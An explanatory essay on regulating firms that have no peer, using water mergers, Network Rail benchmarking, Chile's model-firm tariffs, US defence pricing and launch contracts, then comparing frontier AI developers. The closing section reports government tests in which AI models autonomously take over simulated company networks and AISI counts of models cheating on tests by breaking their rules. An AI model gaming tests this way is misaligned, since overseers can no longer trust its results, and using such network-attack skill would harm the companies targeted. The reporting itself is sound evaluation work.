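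In the 2002 case, Vivendi, a French group that owned three English water companies and 31.4% of a fourth, South Staffordshire, wanted to buy Southern Water. The regulator had used Southern as its benchmark for water operating costs in 1999. Vivendi argued that the Competition Commission, a predecessor of the CMA, could object only if it showed that the regulator already had the minimum number of companies it needed. The commission rejected this, saying the harm was a matter of degree. It found that the merger would weaken the cost models and lose efficiency gains that an independent Southern might have made. Southern's sewerage business, nearly three-quarters of its turnover, raised no concern because Vivendi had no other sewerage interests in Britain.

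Four of the commissioners thought Vivendi could secure South Staffordshire's independence by selling its stake in the company, and that this would be enough. One disagreed, because South Staffordshire already behaved independently and the regulator already treated it as a separate comparator. He wanted Vivendi to also sell Three Valleys, the largest of its three water companies. His objection seems sound, since protecting an existing comparator does not replace the one that disappears.

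In recent cases the buyer has kept both companies but promised to report on them separately. The aim, according to the CMA's *Decision that undertakings might be accepted*, is to restore Ofwat's ability to make comparisons to about its pre-merger level. For Bristol, the CMA's *Notice of consultation* (2022) describes separate figures on costs and their causes, which would let Ofwat set separate wholesale price controls from April 2025. The CMA accepted the undertakings in March 2022. For SES, Pennon also promised to share half of the merger savings with customers by 2030 and to give up any extra allowance for being a small company, as reported in The Water Report's *CMA clears Pennon's purchase of SES Water* (2024).

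Separate figures for each company preserve much of the information in the cost models, especially about terrain and population, but they do not make the managers independent. Two companies with the same owner may adopt the same methods, and the owner has to divide shared costs, such as head office costs, between them. Pennon promised independent checks on the SES figures, which should help with the division of costs but cannot recreate a separate management team with its own ideas.

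Common ownership also weakens the incentive in Shleifer's rule. Suppose one owner has two of n companies, and each company's payment is the average cost of the other n − 1. If one of the pair saves £1, the payment to the other falls by £1/(n − 1), so the owner keeps only

1 − 1/(n − 1)

of each pound. With 17 companies this is 94p, which is hardly worth worrying about. With three companies it is 50p, and with only two it is nothing. Separate accounts are therefore a reasonable remedy in an industry with many owners, but they would not create a yardstick for a single owner with several divisions.

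### How peers filter out common shocks

Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) explains that the results of others help in judging someone's effort only if they carry information about the conditions that person faced. Comparing two firms that face the same weather and energy prices removes part of the uncertainty, but if their luck is unrelated, tying one firm's pay to the other's results simply adds the other's luck to its own. Nalebuff and Stiglitz's *Prizes and Incentives* (1983) similarly concludes that a reward based on relative performance adjusts automatically when a task becomes harder for everyone, because a common difficulty does not alter the gap between the participants.

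To see how many peers a regulator needs for this, suppose that firm i's cost differs from its predicted cost for reasons other than effort by

uᵢ = z + εᵢ

Here z is a common shock that affects every firm equally, with variance V, and εᵢ is firm i's own luck, with variance S. Variance measures how far a quantity tends to spread around its average. Because z and εᵢ are independent, their variances add, so a regulator that sees only firm i faces a total variance of V + S.

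If there are n firms, the regulator can subtract the average of the other n − 1. The common shock z is in both figures and cancels. What remains is firm i's own luck minus the average of its peers' luck:

uᵢ − (average of the others) = εᵢ − (average of the others' ε)

Averaging n − 1 independent pieces of luck reduces their variance to S/(n − 1), so the noise left in the comparison has variance

S + S/(n − 1) = S(1 + 1/(n − 1))

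Suppose V = 9 and S = 1, with costs in millions of pounds. The common shock then typically moves a firm's cost by about £3 million, and the firm's own luck moves it by about £1 million. The table shows how much noise remains.

| Number of firms | Variance of the noise | Typical size (standard deviation) | Share of a saving the firm should keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.06 | £1.03m | 90% |
| 10 | 1.11 | £1.05m | 90% |
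| 5 | 1.25 | £1.12m | 89% |
| 3 | 1.50 | £1.22m | 87% |
| 2 | 2.00 | £1.41m | 83% |
| 1 | 10.00 | £3.16m | 50% |

Going from 17 firms to two raises the variance by less than 1, while losing the last peer raises it by 8. Suppose luck follows a bell curve and a firm spends £3 million more than expected. Luck alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 500 years with 17 firms, about once in 60 years with two, and about once in six years with only one. The regulator could reasonably blame the managers in the first two cases but not in the last.

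The right-hand column shows what this does to incentives. In a standard model of contracts with owners who dislike risk, the best share of a saving for the firm to keep is

b = 1/(1 + k × variance of the noise)

where k is larger when owners dislike risk more or when extra effort quickly becomes more burdensome. The table uses k = 0.1. With 17 firms, the regulator can let a firm keep 90% of what it saves and bear 90% of any overspend, because little of the result is luck. With one firm, a share that high would expose the owners to large losses from the weather, so the best share falls to half.

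### When a peer adds noise

Comparison helps much less when firms have little in common. Suppose V, the variance of the common shock, is only 0.5, and S, the variance of each firm's own luck, is still 1. A firm on its own then has a variance of 1.5, but subtracting a single peer's result raises it to 2, because this removes a small common shock and adds a larger amount of the peer's own luck. With three firms, subtracting the peer average leaves the variance at 1.5. Full subtraction helps only when there are four or more firms.

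The regulator can avoid this by subtracting only part of the peer's result. If it subtracts a fraction w, the remaining variance is

(1 − w)²V + (1 + w²)S

The first term is the part of the common shock that the regulator fails to remove, and the second is the luck of both firms. The sum is smallest when

w = V/(V + S)

With V = 0.5, the best weight is one third and the variance falls to 1.33, so the peer now helps modestly instead of hindering. With V = 9, the best weight is 0.9 and the variance is 1.90, only slightly better than with full subtraction. A regulator should therefore give a peer more weight when most of the variation in its costs comes from shocks common to all firms, and less weight otherwise.

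To choose the weight, the regulator has to know V and S, which it learns by observing several firms over time. A single firm's records can show that its costs vary a lot, but not how much of that variation other firms would have shared.

The calculation also assumes that firms differ only by luck. When they differ in other ways, the regulator has trouble comparing them well before the last merger. Ofwat considers four features essential to a cost model for water: scale, population density, topography and the complexity of treatment. A model with one coefficient for each, plus a constant, has five numbers to estimate. With data from only five companies, the regression would in general fit every cost exactly and show no inefficiency. Extra years of data would help little. To keep comparing so few companies, the regulator would need to know from engineering or other evidence how much hills and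 density should affect costs.

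## Overseeing a firm that has no peer

Britain's main railway network has one owner, Network Rail, which replaced the failed company Railtrack in 2002. The National Audit Office's *Regulating Network Rail's efficiency* (2011) places regulated industries on a scale. At one end, competition pushes firms to economise and the regulator needs little information. Water, which has several regional companies, is further along. Network Rail is at the far end, with no domestic peer, no shareholders and government-guaranteed debts, so its regulator needs the most information and has the fewest sources of it. In 2009–10 that regulator, now the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), spent £14.3 million on work other than safety, while Network Rail spent £6.4 billion.

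Regulators of a firm with no peer have looked for evidence in its history, in other countries and inside the firm. They have also had engineers design an efficient company on paper, made suppliers certify their costs, and invited other firms to take over the work.

### The firm's own past

The easiest substitute for a peer is the firm's own accounts from last year. If the firm managed on £100 million then, the regulator can ask why it needs more now. But this weakens the firm's incentive to cut costs, because any savings can lead to a lower allowance the next year. This ratchet effect is strongest when the regulator has only the firm's own results.

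Suppose a monopoly spends £110 million a year. Its managers could save £10 million a year, but they value the burden of the effort at £6 million a year. The regulator has fixed revenue at £110 million for the first year and will set second-year revenue equal to the firm's first-year spending. The table shows the firm's gain after subtracting the burden of effort.

| What the firm does | Year 1 | Year 2 | Total |
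|---|---|---|---|
| Saves in both years | +£4m | −£6m | −£2m |
| Saves in year 1 only | +£4m | −£10m | −£6m |
| Saves in year 2 only | £0 | +£4m | +£4m |
| Never saves | £0 | £0 | £0 |

A firm that saves straight away gains £4 million in the first year. In the second year its revenue is only £100 million, so it has to keep up the effort for no reward. It does better by waiting until the last year, when no further review will take the saving away. Real regulators keep holding reviews, so a real firm may go on waiting.

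A firm that cared only about the first year would cut its costs immediately and so show the regulator what the work ought to cost. In this example, the firm does this only if it values a pound next year at less than 40p today. This is why Armstrong and Sappington accept repeated observation of a monopolist as a substitute for comparison with peers only if the monopolist is short-sighted.

The regulator could promise to leave revenue at £110 million for both years. The firm would then save in both and gain £8 million, but customers would get nothing until the third year. Five-year price caps are a compromise between these two outcomes.

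Judging a firm by its own old accounts also requires stable circumstances, because those accounts may come from a year with different energy prices. A peer's accounts would come from the same year.

Network Rail's early history shows how comparing a firm only with its own past can flatter it. After a fatal accident at Hatfield in October 2000, spending on maintenance and renewals rose sharply. By 2003–04 it was 137% above its average for the four years before the accident, partly because the company was working through a backlog. ORR estimated that Network Rail made efficiency savings of 27% over the next five years, worth £1.8 billion in 2008–09. This was less than the 31% ORR had assumed but still looks impressive. Yet the National Audit Office reports that, on ORR's estimates, the company was as far behind the best European railways in 2008 as in 2003. These findings can both be true if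 the best railways were cutting their costs at a similar rate, which nobody could have learned from Network Rail's own records.

A firm can also improve on its past performance by postponing work. Network Rail planned to spend about £1 billion less on renewing old track and signalling, and Public Finance's *PAC calls for reform of 'cosy' rail regulator* reports that Parliament's Public Accounts Committee could not tell whether this was efficient or just delayed the cost. The question remains open in ORR's assessment of the year to March 2026, which found real progress on efficiency, but also that inflation had led the company to cut renewals in England and Wales to 83% of the original plan. ORR asked for more evidence of how the company would protect the network's condition.

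### Railways abroad

Network Rail had no domestic peer, so ORR compared it with foreign railways. ORR's *International cost efficiency benchmarking of Network Rail* (2010) describes the method. The International Union of Railways collects figures on costs, track and traffic from its members. ORR and the University of Leeds fitted a cost model to these figures, much as Ofwat does for water companies. The model covered maintenance and renewals and gave each railway a score. A score of 0.60 means that one of the best railways would have done the same work for 60% of the money.

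| Exercise | Years of data | Railways compared | Network Rail's estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 price review | 1996–2006 | 13 | 40% to the best, 37% to the upper quartile |
| 2010 update | 1996–2008 | 12 | 34–40% to the best, 29–37% to the upper quartile |
| 2013 price review | 1996–2010 | 10 | 13–24% |

ORR adjusted the gap before using it to set a target. In the 2008 review it started from the 37% gap to the upper quartile, which it expected to narrow to 35% by the start of the new price period, and assumed that Network Rail could close two-thirds of it in five years. After weighing other evidence, it settled on savings of 22% for maintenance and renewals, or 21% with operating costs included. Network Rail had proposed 13%. According to ORR, the argument in the end was mostly about how fast the company could change and less about the size of the gap.

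But the size of the gap was disputed. Network Rail hired two consultancies, LECG and Horton 4, to attack the model. They argued that the data were still experimental, that the model left out wages and the condition of the assets, and that some railways might look cheap because they were neglecting their track. LECG also proposed a different model. Smith and Wheat (2008), who were not neutral because they had built the original model with ORR, defended it in *A Response to the LECG and Horton 4 Consulting Reports*.

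Smith and Wheat replied that LECG's model forced the efficiency of every railway to move in the same direction over time. It implied that Network Rail had improved every year after Hatfield, when its costs were out of control. More importantly, even LECG's model gave Network Rail a score of 0.70, a gap of 30%. The preferred model gave 0.60, and the six versions that Smith and Wheat list ranged from 0.54 to 0.70. Network Rail's rank among the 13 railways was much less certain, varying from seventh to twelfth.

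Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks when they all use the same data and omit the same factors. ORR argued that some of the omitted factors would help Network Rail and others would hurt it, so it had no reason to expect the result to change much. That is a fair starting assumption, but it doesn't show that the factors cancel out. ORR got stronger evidence by sending engineers to look. Its consultants compared Network Rail with four foreign railways, adjusted the figures to make them comparable, and found cost differences of 25–50%. They traced these partly to how the company hired contractors and closed lines for work, but the National Audit Office found that a significant part of the gap remained unexplained.

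Neglected track was a serious worry, as postponed pipe replacement is in the water industry, and Network Rail had been spending heavily to catch up. ORR's *PR13 Efficiency Benchmarking of Network Rail using LICB* (2013) corrects for this catch-up spending. Network Rail had 31,082 km of track in 2007 and its own policy implied renewing 2.3% of the rail each year, or 715 km, but it had renewed 1,039 km. ORR therefore multiplied the £1,015 million spent on track renewals by 715/1,039, or 0.69, and entered about £698 million in the model. It could not make the same correction for the other railways because too few of them reported how much they renewed.

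The comparison also depended on how each railway defined renewals. Network Rail found that it had been counting some spending on signalling, telecoms and machinery as renewals, while other railways counted it as enhancements, which the model left out. The members of the international union agreed common rules, and Network Rail reclassified its figures back to 2003. Every correction lowered its reported costs. ORR accepted them all because the members had agreed the rules together.

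ORR then tried 21 statistical models and kept four. Five of the rejected models put every railway at or very near the efficient frontier for the whole period, which left Network Rail with almost no efficiency gap. ORR considered this implausible, and it probably was, but the same data could support anything from no inefficiency to a great deal, depending on how a model divided unexplained costs between waste and chance. One of the four models ORR kept treated all unexplained costs as waste. ORR cut the gap estimated by that model by a quarter to allow for chance, which would turn a score of 0.60 into 0.70. It admitted that the size of the cut was a judgement.

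*Regional Benchmarking of the British Rail Infrastructure Manager* (2016) reports a gap of 13–24%. We can't treat the fall from 34–40% as a measure of Network Rail's progress, because the definitions, the models and the list of countries also changed.

ORR planned another European comparison for its 2018 review but had to drop it. Network Rail belonged to the international project and had passed on the project's data before, but technical and administrative barriers kept it from doing so in time for this review, according to ORR's *PR18 Econometric top-down benchmarking of Network Rail* (2018). ORR was depending on the firm it regulated for access to data on that firm's peers, though there is no sign of bad faith. In July 2025 ORR instead hired a consultancy, Rebel, to compare Network Rail with foreign railways for £140,000, under a contract due to end in February 2026. According to the contract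 notice, ORR's *Benchmarking of international railway infrastructure managers' expenditure* (2025), the work is meant to explain any gap as well as measure it.

### Electricity grids across Europe

Most European countries have only one national electricity transmission operator, which runs the high-voltage lines, so regulators have no domestic peer to compare it with. They worked together on a project called TCB18, which the Council of European Energy Regulators commissioned and the consultancy Sumicsid carried out. It compared 17 electricity operators using data envelopment analysis, which checks whether a combination of real firms could do the same work at lower cost.

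The technique has trouble with unusual firms and misreported data, which matters a good deal when the comparison covers 17 operators spread from Portugal to the Baltic. A group of operators commissioned a critique from Oxera, published in 2020, which argued that data errors and weak modelling made the results unfit for setting revenues. The operators had an interest in that conclusion, but Network Rail's consultants had raised the same objections about railways, and nobody has found a way to resolve them when firms differ in terrain, wages, accounting and law all at once.

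Operators have also challenged the comparison in court, where confidentiality creates another problem. To contest its score, an operator must check the figures of the operators that set the benchmark, but they supplied those figures on the understanding that rivals and customers would not see them. If the regulator withholds the figures, the operator must accept a revenue cut without being able to check the basis for it. If the regulator releases them, foreign operators that answer to other regulators may stop taking part. ORR faced the same choice and kept every railway's results confidential except Network Rail's. A domestic regulator such as Ofwat rarely faces this problem because it can require all its companies to publish their costs.

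### Units inside one firm

After losing the European data, ORR compared Network Rail's ten regional routes with each other. All the routes maintained track, signals and bridges, and they reported their costs under the same definitions, so differences in law, currency and accounting no longer affected the comparison.

Whether a firm contains units worth comparing depends on how it is organised. *Incentives, Information, and Organizational Form* (Maskin, Qian and Xu, 2000) contrasts two structures. Before the Second World War, Ford had specialised departments for production, sales and purchasing, while General Motors had fairly self-contained divisions, such as Chevrolet and Pontiac, each doing the whole job for its own cars. A head office can learn something about Chevrolet's managers from Pontiac's results, because events such as a rise in the price of steel affect both divisions. It learns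 much less about the head of sales from the purchasing department's results.

Their condition concerns how much noise remains in one manager's results after the best possible comparison with another's. If both sets of results have variance σ² for reasons other than effort, and correlation r, the remaining noise is

σ²(1 − r²)

The total variance in the earlier example of common shocks was 10. Comparing two divisions with a correlation of 0.9 reduces it to 1.9. Comparing two departments with a correlation of 0.2 reduces it only to 9.6, so that comparison is hardly worth making. Under the earlier formula for sharing savings, a divisional manager should bear about 84% of the result and a department head about 51%.

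Maskin and colleagues apply the idea to whole economies. The Soviet Union had about sixty ministries, each specialising in an industry such as steel or mining, and does not seem to have made them compete on performance. China's regions each produced a similar range of goods, and the country constantly ranked its provinces, cities and townships. Some county governments used the annual ranking of townships by profit rate as a main test of their officials. Data from 520 Chinese state-owned enterprises support the assumption behind these comparisons, that performance varies less between regions than between industries.

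In the model, regional divisions improve incentives only for middle managers, those in charge of a region or an industry. The choice of structure makes no difference to the top manager's incentives, because the top manager is responsible for shocks that hit every plant, and rearranging the levels below doesn't supply a second organisation that faced the same shocks under someone else. An outside overseer who compares routes can therefore find that Kent is run worse than Scotland, but can't tell from this whether the chief executive is any good.

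ORR's results were modest even for the routes. On figures for 2011–12 to 2015–16, the average route scored 84% of the modelled frontier, so it could notionally have spent 16% less. Scotland averaged 92% and Kent 78%. But Sussex fell from 98% to 81% in one year, and Wessex from 100% to 79% in three. Management seldom deteriorates that fast, so the scores probably contain a lot of noise, especially since renewal spending varies a lot from year to year. ORR also lacked data on terrain and on the age and condition of assets. It called the scores "notional" and used them only to check other evidence.

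A finer comparison covered 37 maintenance delivery units, the local teams that do most of the upkeep. Their average scores ranged from 0.63 in Cardiff, and in Lancashire and Cumbria, to 0.97 in Perth. Network Rail had already made a similar comparison itself and used it to set its units' budgets for three years. An internal yardstick is strongest when the company uses it, because the company can reward or replace the managers it compares. A regulator that sets one revenue for the whole firm lacks that power. If it moves money from Cardiff to Perth, the company's total revenue stays the same.

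The firm also owns the units being compared and can reorganise them. ORR's *Cost Benchmarking of Network Rail* (2020) reports that the ten routes became eight after two mergers, and that Network Rail then created five regions above 14 routes. Each change interrupts the data series the regulator needs. Firms reorganise for many reasons, and they would not normally need permission to merge two of their own divisions. A merger between water companies, by contrast, needs clearance because it removes a comparator.

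Like any yardstick, internal comparison also misses waste that all the units share, such as head office paying too much for rails. The average route was 16% behind the best in Britain, but that route may have been far behind those in the Netherlands or Switzerland. ORR still uses the method. Its page *Monitoring Network Rail's performance* lists new comparisons of the maintenance units published on 30 September 2026.

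### A company on paper

When a firm has no real peer, its regulator can try to invent one. Chile has done this for electricity distribution since a 1982 reform. Engineers design a hypothetical efficient company to serve a given area, with its actual customers and geography. They work out how many kilometres of line, transformers, vans and staff it would need, price them at current rates, and add a return on the investment. The real company may charge what this model company would need. If the real company's costs are lower, it keeps the difference until the next review, four years later.

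The design leaves out the real firm's past spending, so in principle it avoids the ratchet effect, and it needs no second firm. But somebody has to decide what an efficient company needs, such as how many vans. For most of the scheme's history in Chile, the regulator and the companies, which had opposite interests, each commissioned a study. When the results differed, the law gave the regulator's figure a weight of two-thirds and the companies' figure one-third.

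Suppose the regulator's consultants estimate the cost at £90 million and the company's consultants estimate it at £120 million. The allowed cost is then £100 million. If the company's consultants find reasons to raise their estimate to £135 million, the allowed cost rises to £105 million. Each extra £3 million of claimed cost brings the company £1 million a year, and each £3 million that the regulator's side leaves out saves customers £2 million. The company therefore has a reason to overstate the cost and the regulator has a reason to understate it, so the weighted average of their estimates matches the efficient cost only by luck. Chile abandoned the formula in 2019 in favour of a single study, with a panel of experts to settle disputes. This removes the reward for exaggeration but makes the result depend more on one set of consultants.

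Engineers designing a model firm can say what an efficient power line costs because many companies have built power lines and suppliers publish prices for the parts. The model firm therefore still relies on comparators, but for parts of the business rather than the whole, and it works best for mature technology. If only one company has ever done the work, the engineers will have to ask that company how it is done, and their model will probably look very much like that company.

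Chile also checked the results against real companies. The law aimed at a return of 10% before tax, and required an adjustment if the industry's overall return under the new tariffs fell outside 6% to 14%. This sensibly guarded against a design that no real company could match, but it brought the actual companies' costs back into a calculation meant to exclude them.

### Certified costs

The US government buys many weapons and spare parts that only one company makes. Since the Truth in Negotiations Act of 1962, it has required a supplier in this position to provide its cost or pricing data before they agree on a price, and to certify that the data are accurate, complete and current. Government auditors can check the data, and the government can reduce the price afterwards if, for example, the supplier did not disclose a subcontractor's lower quotation. The requirement generally does not apply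 when there is real price competition, because the government can then compare offers, or when the supplier is selling a commercial product.

Certification probably deters lying quite well, since a false certificate exposes the company to repayment and possibly to prosecution. But it doesn't prevent waste, because a contractor whose factory takes 1,000 hours to build a part that should take 700 can truthfully certify 1,000. The way officials negotiate profit can make this worse. If they allow 10% on top of expected costs, a contractor earns $100,000 on a part that costs $1 million. If it learns to make the part for $700,000, its profit falls to $70,000 the next time the price is negotiated.

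The rule also has a lower limit, because certification is expensive for both sides. In 2018 Congress raised the contract threshold from $750,000 to $2 million. In February 2019 the Defense Department's inspector general reported on 47 parts that the military had bought from TransDigm, an aircraft parts maker, most of them under contracts too small to trigger the rule. The inspector general counted profit above 15% of cost as excess and found $16.1 million of it on 46 of the 47 parts. The profit on one part was more than 4,400%. The contracting officers had followed the regulations, but they had often judged a price by comparing it with what the government had previously paid the same sole supplier.

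TransDigm refunded the $16.1 million but maintained that it had done nothing unlawful. The inspector general could calculate the excess only after obtaining the company's costs, so cost data are clearly useful even without a peer. But the 15% was a judgement about profit, and the report did not establish whether the parts should have cost what TransDigm spent to make them.

### The threat of replacement

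A monopoly with no current competitor may still worry about a future one. In *Why Regulate Utilities?* (1968), Harold Demsetz suggested making use of this. A government could auction the right to be the only supplier and give it to the firm that offers customers the lowest price. Several firms would compete to become the water company, for example, and the government could learn from their bids what the work costs. This is called franchise bidding, or competition for the market.

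The problems with auctioning a monopoly franchise start after the award. In 1976, Oliver Williamson studied a cable television franchise that Oakland, California, had awarded by auction. The winner had offered a basic service for $1.70 a month. It then fell behind schedule, its costs exceeded its forecasts, and it asked for easier terms. The city renegotiated, because replacing the firm would have meant further delay and a legal fight over half-built cables. A firm that expects to renegotiate can bid low, win, and recover the money later. When the franchise comes up for renewal, the incumbent also knows the true costs and has the trained staff, so outsiders may decide not to bid.

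*Dynamic Yardstick Regulation*, by Antoine Faure-Grimaud and Sönje Reiche, describes an approach that requires less than an auction. In their model, one firm holds the market and another may enter later, with costs that tend to resemble the incumbent's. They prove that this possibility alone lets a regulator remove all the profit the incumbent could make from hiding low costs, if the regulator and the incumbent can sign a long-term contract.

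One version of the contract works as a deposit. If the incumbent reports low costs, the regulator reimburses them. If it reports high costs, it pays a fee at the start and the regulator then reimburses it at the high rate. If an entrant later arrives and also has high costs, the regulator returns the fee with a premium.

In an invented case, a low-cost firm would gain £20 million over the life of the contract by claiming high costs. An entrant has high costs with a probability of 75% if the incumbent truly does, and 25% if it does not. Let F be the fee and R the sum that the regulator pays back, and suppose that entry happens with probability π. Ignoring interest, an honest high-cost firm breaks even if

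F = 0.75πR

A liar expects to get back only 0.25πR, so it expects to lose 0.5πR on the deposit. Setting this loss equal to the £20 million gain gives the payments in the table.

| Chance of entry (π) | Fee paid at the start | Sum returned if a high-cost entrant arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | £30m | £80m |
| 10% | £30m | £400m |
| 1% | £30m | £4,000m |

The fee is the same in every row, but the payment grows as entry becomes less likely. With a 1% chance of entry, an honest firm pays £30 million for a less than 1% chance of receiving £4 billion. No finance ministry would agree to those terms, and no firm would believe it would be paid. The theorem holds for any chance of entry above zero because the model puts no limit on payments here, much as the earlier reporting scheme worked for any correlation above zero.

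A long contract is essential. Without one, the regulator would have no reason to return the money when the entrant arrived, because it would already have the information it wanted. The incumbent could also collect the high rate for years and leave as soon as a rival appeared. *Dynamic Yardstick Regulation* adds that the threat works on every firm except the last. The prospect of a second entrant can discipline the first, but no firm follows the last entrant, so it keeps the benefit of its private information.

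### National-security launches

For nearly nine years, the US military had essentially one company to launch its important satellites. Boeing and Lockheed Martin merged their rocket businesses into United Launch Alliance (ULA) in December 2006, with the government's approval, because there did not seem to be enough work for two. The government bought launches from ULA under negotiated contracts and paid separately to keep its launch pads and staff ready. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, warned that the Defense Department was preparing to buy rockets in bulk without enough information about what they should cost.

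SpaceX was by then flying its own rocket, the Falcon 9, which it had developed partly with NASA money. In 2014 it sued the Air Force for placing a large order with ULA without competition, and they settled early the next year. The Air Force certified the Falcon 9 for national-security missions in May 2015. In April 2016 it awarded SpaceX a contract to launch a GPS satellite for $82.7 million, which officials said was about 40% below the government's own estimate. That estimate would have been nearly $140 million, and it must have been based largely on years of buying from ULA.

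This clearly shows that a buyer with one supplier can be badly wrong about what something should cost. The government had audits, certified data and a long purchasing history, but its estimate had still not come close to $82.7 million.

The 40% gap between SpaceX's price and ULA's is a poor measure of how much ULA had been wasting. ULA did not bid for the 2016 contract, so the two firms did not compete directly on price. SpaceX designed its rocket differently, made more of the parts itself and sold launches to commercial customers, which spread its fixed costs over more flights. Part of the gap therefore reflects better technology that ULA's managers could not have adopted by trying harder. SpaceX may also have priced its first such mission low to get into the market. In March 2017 it won another GPS launch for $96.5 million, 17% more than the first.

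Later prices are even harder to compare with the early ones. In April 2025 the Space Force announced expected awards for 54 missions over several years. SpaceX's 28 missions came to $5.9 billion, ULA's 19 to $5.4 billion and Blue Origin's seven to $2.4 billion, which average roughly $210 million, $280 million and $340 million per mission. These missions include heavier satellites, harder orbits and special services, so the averages don't show that prices have more than doubled since 2016. The Space Force also gave the companies different work, so the averages don't show that Blue Origin is the least efficient.

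Faure-Grimaud and Reiche's condition that the entrant's costs resemble the incumbent's also fits this case badly. The more SpaceX's success came from a new way of building rockets, the less its costs showed about how hard ULA's managers had been working. They did show that another company could do the job for much less, which probably mattered more to the government. The government has paid to keep that knowledge. In 2020 it gave ULA about 60% of its next round of launches and SpaceX about 40%, when it could have given them all to one company.

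The threat took years to emerge, though. ULA had been the sole supplier since 2006, and SpaceX could challenge it because NASA and commercial satellite owners had bought enough Falcon 9 flights to prove the rocket. If the military had been the only customer for rockets, a newcomer would have had no way to build a record, and the Air Force would have had no second price to compare with ULA's.

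## How frontier AI developers are compared with one another today

An overseer of frontier AI today has several companies doing the same kind of work to compare, unlike the Air Force before SpaceX. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, counted five to ten such firms in the United States. No regulator sets AI developers' prices by comparing the companies, but government institutes run the same tests on rival models, and outside reviewers grade the companies' safety practices.

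### One test for two developers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, according to AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, while the next best model averaged 16 steps. Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

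Anthropic's model looks twice as good, but each model had only ten runs. If the two models were equally capable and nine of the 20 runs succeeded, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about 37% of the time. Mythos Preview also finished a second simulation that no model had completed before, which is other evidence that it was ahead. But the 32-step test on its own is a weak basis for ranking the two companies.

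When only Mythos Preview had finished the test in April, AISI could not tell whether Anthropic had found something unusual or whether other developers were about to do the same. GPT-5.5's matching result was much better evidence that the whole field had advanced, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that it pointed to a general trend. This trend is an example of the common shock in the yardstick competition model, and it mattered in practice because defenders had expected a longer head start. If Anthropic had been the only developer, AISI would have had no second result to compare with the first.

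Like Ofwat, AISI has to adjust for circumstances. A model does better when it can process more tokens (the fragments of text it reads and writes), and tokens cost money. In a separate set of shorter tasks, AISI therefore limits every model to 2.5 million tokens per task. Scores under this limit understate what the models can do, but no model scores higher just because it was allowed more tokens.

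In February, AISI used those tasks to estimate that the length of cyber task a model could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Leaving out any one model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the trend did not depend on a single model. It might well depend on having more than one company, however, since a single company's models would provide far fewer data points.

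### When the test becomes too easy

By May, Mythos Preview was solving all six of AISI's longest short-form tasks every time, and GPT-5.5 was solving five of the six every time. A test that every model passes cannot rank them. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, express the problem as an equation for model i's score:

sᵢ = qᵢ + ξᵢ + εᵢ/B

Here qᵢ is the model's true quality, ξᵢ is a systematic bias (for instance, from training on the test questions), εᵢ is random noise, and B is the validity of the test. B is highest when the tasks are about as hard as the best models can manage. Noise with a standard deviation of 4 points adds 2 points of uncertainty to the estimate of quality when B is 2, but 8 points when B is 0.5. To keep B high, testers must keep writing harder tasks, and Esposito and Zhang argue that few people have the expertise to do it. The difficulty is real,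 although part of their evidence comes from micro1, a company that supplies such experts.

Governments have kept testing models. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Britain's AISI and America's CAISI jointly compared Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, with other models on a test of exploiting software flaws. AISI also built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger defences and no deliberately planted route in, and published the results for three OpenAI models on 1 December.

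| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The run counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and the times and costs from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Both Astra models succeeded every time, so their results differ only in time and cost. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. A configuration error also let the models start closer to their goal than AISI intended. That error weakens any claim about how they would perform against a real company, but it matters less for comparing them with one another if they all started from the same point.

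*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) compares two new OpenAI models with an older one on AISI's hardest test. AISI says it expects to test other developers' models in future. Until it does, the test offers only the kind of comparison that the overseer of a sole developer would have. The results show a large improvement at OpenAI, but not whether Anthropic or Google has improved as much.

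### Capability, conduct and effort

To judge safety, an overseer has to compare developers on something other than their models' skill at attacking networks, because that skill doesn't show how careful a developer is. AISI has started to do this by counting how often models broke the rules of its cyber tests to reach the goal by a shortcut, which it calls cheating. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates, each from 475 runs.

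| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

The difference between the top and bottom of the table is about three times its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance. This assumes the runs are independent, which understates the standard error if many of them repeat the same task. The difference between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 is slightly larger than its standard error and could easily be due to chance.

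The ranking also hides a problem common to all five models. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, AISI wrote that "every model we have tested for this behaviour attempted to cheat". Even Mythos Preview, which ranked best, cheated in about one run in 13. A ranking cannot show what rate of cheating is acceptable, just as it cannot show how much sewage in rivers is acceptable.

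These rates describe how models behave, which depends on both the difficulty of the problem and the developer's effort. There is less data on effort itself, and much of the relevant work never shows up in a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the examples of protecting secret algorithms and watching for sabotage by insiders, and argue that regulators should oversee a developer's procedures as well as its models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that the means of measuring responsible AI are growing, but unevenly and more slowly than the use of AI.

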